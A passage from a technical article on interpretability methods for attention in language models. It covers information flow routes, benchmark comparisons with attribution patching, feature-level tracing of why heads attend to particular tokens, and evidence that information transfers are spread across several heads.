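Shifting attention can matter when it targets the right tokens, as it did with the label words in GPT-2 XL. Uniformly increasing attention to every comma and "the" also affects heads for which those tokens hold no useful information.

### Information flow routes

A better map would be based on the vectors that attention moves and would show their path through several layers. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds such a map with an algorithm that works backwards from the prediction.

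1. Start with the final token's state after the last layer.
2. Split that state into the vectors that were added to form it, which are the token's previous state, the MLP output, and each head's part from each source token.
3. Score every vector by how close it is to the sum.
4. Keep the vectors that score above a threshold $\tau$.
5. Move to the states that the kept vectors came from, and repeat down to the embeddings.

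For a state $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the score of $z_j$ is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector that is at least as far from $y$ as the zero vector is scores 0.

Suppose a prompt has the three tokens "Beats", "Music" and "by", and the model has two layers with one head each. For simplicity, the MLPs and each token's attention to itself add nothing. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm gives the following result.

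| State | Incoming vector | Distance to the state | $p$ | Importance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "by" after layer 2: (12, 8) | "by" after layer 1: (4, 2) | 14 | 6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| | from "Music": (8, 4) | 8 | 12 | 0.60 | Yes |
| | from "Beats": (0, 2) | 18 | 2 | 0.10 | No |
| "by" after layer 1: (4, 2) | its embedding: (5, 2) | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | Yes |
| | from "Music": (0, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | No |
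| | from "Beats": (−1, −1) | 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| "Music" after layer 1: (3, 5) | its embedding: (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| | from "Beats": (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | Yes |

In the first block, the entries of (12, 8) add up to 20 and the vector from "Music" is at a distance of 8, so $p = 20 - 8 = 12$. The algorithm keeps that edge, so it also examines "Music" after layer 1, where most of the state came from "Beats". The finished map contains a route from "Beats" through "Music" to "by", but no direct one. With a threshold of 0.05, it would contain both.

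The algorithm scores each step separately, so high scores on both steps don't prove that the relayed route carried information from "Beats" to the final token. "Beats" supplies 75% of the state at "Music", and "Music" supplies 60% of the final state, but the head in layer 2 may copy only what "Music" had in its own embedding and nothing that came from "Beats". The scores also measure how close a vector is to the whole state, not how much it affects the answer, so a vector that only helps the model produce grammatical English can rank as highly as one that carries "Apple".

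### How well the routes agree with patching

Ferrando and Voita first compared their routes with the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. The routes contained most of the circuit's heads, plus several that were active in nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the routes for prompts with three different names, which is the comparison used in patching.

Ferrando and Voita also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. An earlier patching study had used prompts with the year 01 as a contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for 01, and became less important only for 00. They argue that patching is fragile because its result depends on the chosen contrast. But a head can be equally active for 32 and 01 and still bring different information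 to the final token. A map of active heads misses that difference, which patching can detect.

The method took 5 seconds on 50 name-copying prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. It also works on ordinary text, where there is no obvious contrasting prompt. In 1,000 sentences from the web, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers of Llama 2 7B.

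Results are less favourable on an independent benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Each method ranks the connections between a model's heads and MLPs. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections and replaces what passes through the others with values from a contrasting prompt. The score is the gap between the remaining circuit and the full model, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

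| Task | Model | Random ranking | Information flow routes | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Name copying | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Name copying | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Hard science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

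Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The version in the table needs only a handful of runs, so it avoids most of the computation that ordinary patching requires. Information flow routes beat a random ranking in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, though in two of those by no more than 0.03. On name copying, they did worse than random in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and only slightly better in Qwen-2.5 (0.69 against 0.72).

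The benchmark favours methods that use the same contrasting prompts as the evaluation, but this can't explain most of the gap. When Mueller and colleagues replaced activations with averages instead of values from contrasting prompts, attribution patching still scored 0.04 on name copying in Llama. The gap more likely exists because attribution patching, unlike information flow routes, ranks a connection by its estimated effect on the answer.

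By contrast, both methods scored 0.71 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on one small model in the benchmark, which the researchers trained to copy names through a known circuit. The score measures how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the rest. Exact patching scored only 0.28, perhaps because it was run on fewer examples. The benchmark also doesn't test which source token a connection reads from, so it covers only part of what the routes describe.

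A more recent method does remove the edges it finds. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, score each edge by its weight times the length of its value vector, leave out the attention sink, and trace the strongest edges back from the final token for four steps. In GPT-2 small, deleting these edges lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 5.30 points on average, compared with 0.13 for deleting the same number of random edges.

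The comparison exaggerates the method's success because a random edge usually has very little weight, so cutting the chosen edges removes far more attention than cutting random ones. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that they haven't measured how much of the gap this explains. The chosen edges also included some of the heads known from earlier studies but missed others. A large loss shows that the map includes something the model needs, but not that the map is complete.

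### Why a head attends to one token and not another

All of these maps take the attention weights as given, so they can show that "by" attends to "Music", but not why it attends to "Music" instead of "owned". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic to answer that question.

They first split the vector at each token into features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions that people can often interpret. One feature might be active on words for yellow, another on bananas. Let the reading token have features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the token it reads have features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Since the attention score is a dot product of two linear transformations, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

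$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\, f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j$$

The full sum also has terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders don't capture. A large positive term means that this pair of features makes the head attend more to the token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to every link between features in adjacent layers, so they know which heads' scores to examine. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the singular vectors of a head's query-key matrix to look for the signals behind its attention.

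Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku said "Yes". It said "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads, which they call concordance and discordance heads, that attend from the colour word to "banana". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

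| Colour in the question | Effect on concordance heads' attention to "banana" | Effect on discordance heads' attention to "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red | Lowers it | Raises it |

Concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties at the colour word, which leads to "Yes". Discordance heads activate a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". Different heads read the features at "banana" in the two prompts, but the features themselves didn't differ in any way that would explain the answers.

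To test this, the researchers kept the question about yellow but weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums, distinguishing the correct "18+5=23" from the incorrect "18+6=23".

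The explanation and the interventions agree in this case, but it is one of a few chosen examples, which don't give a success rate. Kamath and colleagues also point out that their method explains attention scores, not weights. The weights depend on how a token's score compares with the scores of all the others. If a pair of features adds 5 points to every token's score, it contributes a lot to each score but doesn't change the weights. The researchers can inspect the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

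The autoencoders' errors can also hide part of the mechanism. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team found that heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active on that option. They couldn't fully trace how the model had computed the feature, because much of the input from other tokens was in the error terms.

### One transfer spread over several heads

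The interventions on Claude often had to cover many heads. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude normally continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues prevented this by weakening a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. So some of the heads were backups that begin to attend only when others stop, but even with the other patterns frozen, several heads had to change together.

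*Progress on Attention*, an earlier Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, tested more directly whether a single transfer can use several heads at once. The team trained a replacement for one attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of the replacement's 100,000 features moved between tokens through its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A second version, which limited each feature to one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

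Some transfers also seem to span more than one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They describe the work as preliminary and say the single-head result moved them moderately towards thinking that transfers are spread across heads. Features that can combine heads have more freedom than features limited to one head, so some improvement was likely even if the model used one head per transfer.

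In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from intervening on a model's weights. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. They trained this decomposition so that the model needs only a few pieces for any given input and removing any combination of the others does little harm.

In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous token head. The largest piece of the query matrix affects this head and others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

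The heads appear to move different information. Their value-output maps mostly read different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would. Several heads could therefore carry more from the previous token than one head can, although Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

Besides directing attention to previous tokens, the query piece directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks when combined with a different piece of the key matrix. The model needs it on 96.7% of tokens, so removing it disturbs several kinds of transfer at once. The experiment also used a model much smaller than GPT-2 XL, and it measured the change in attention rather than the damage to predictions.

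If these results hold in larger models, a study that tests one head at a time can mislead in two ways. Suppose eight heads each carry an eighth of the information needed at the final token. Removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even without self-repair, so a researcher might conclude that none of them matters. And if a head attends to both the previous token and punctuation, removing it doesn't show how much either function matters on its own.

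Information flow routes can have the same problem. Ferrando and Voita remove weak contributions from individual heads before adding up the heads' contributions from each token. If twelve heads each contributed 0.02 from the same token, a threshold of 0.03 would remove all twelve contributions, although together they supply 0.24 of the state. Ferrando and Voita report that this step made no significant difference in their experiments.

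Results about tokens and layers are safer than results about heads. Geva and colleagues blocked edges in every head at once, so it didn't matter how the transfer was divided among them. The division matters more for the name-copying circuit of 26 heads, because heads that each make a small contribution could easily have been left out. This might be one reason the circuit failed the hardest completeness tests.
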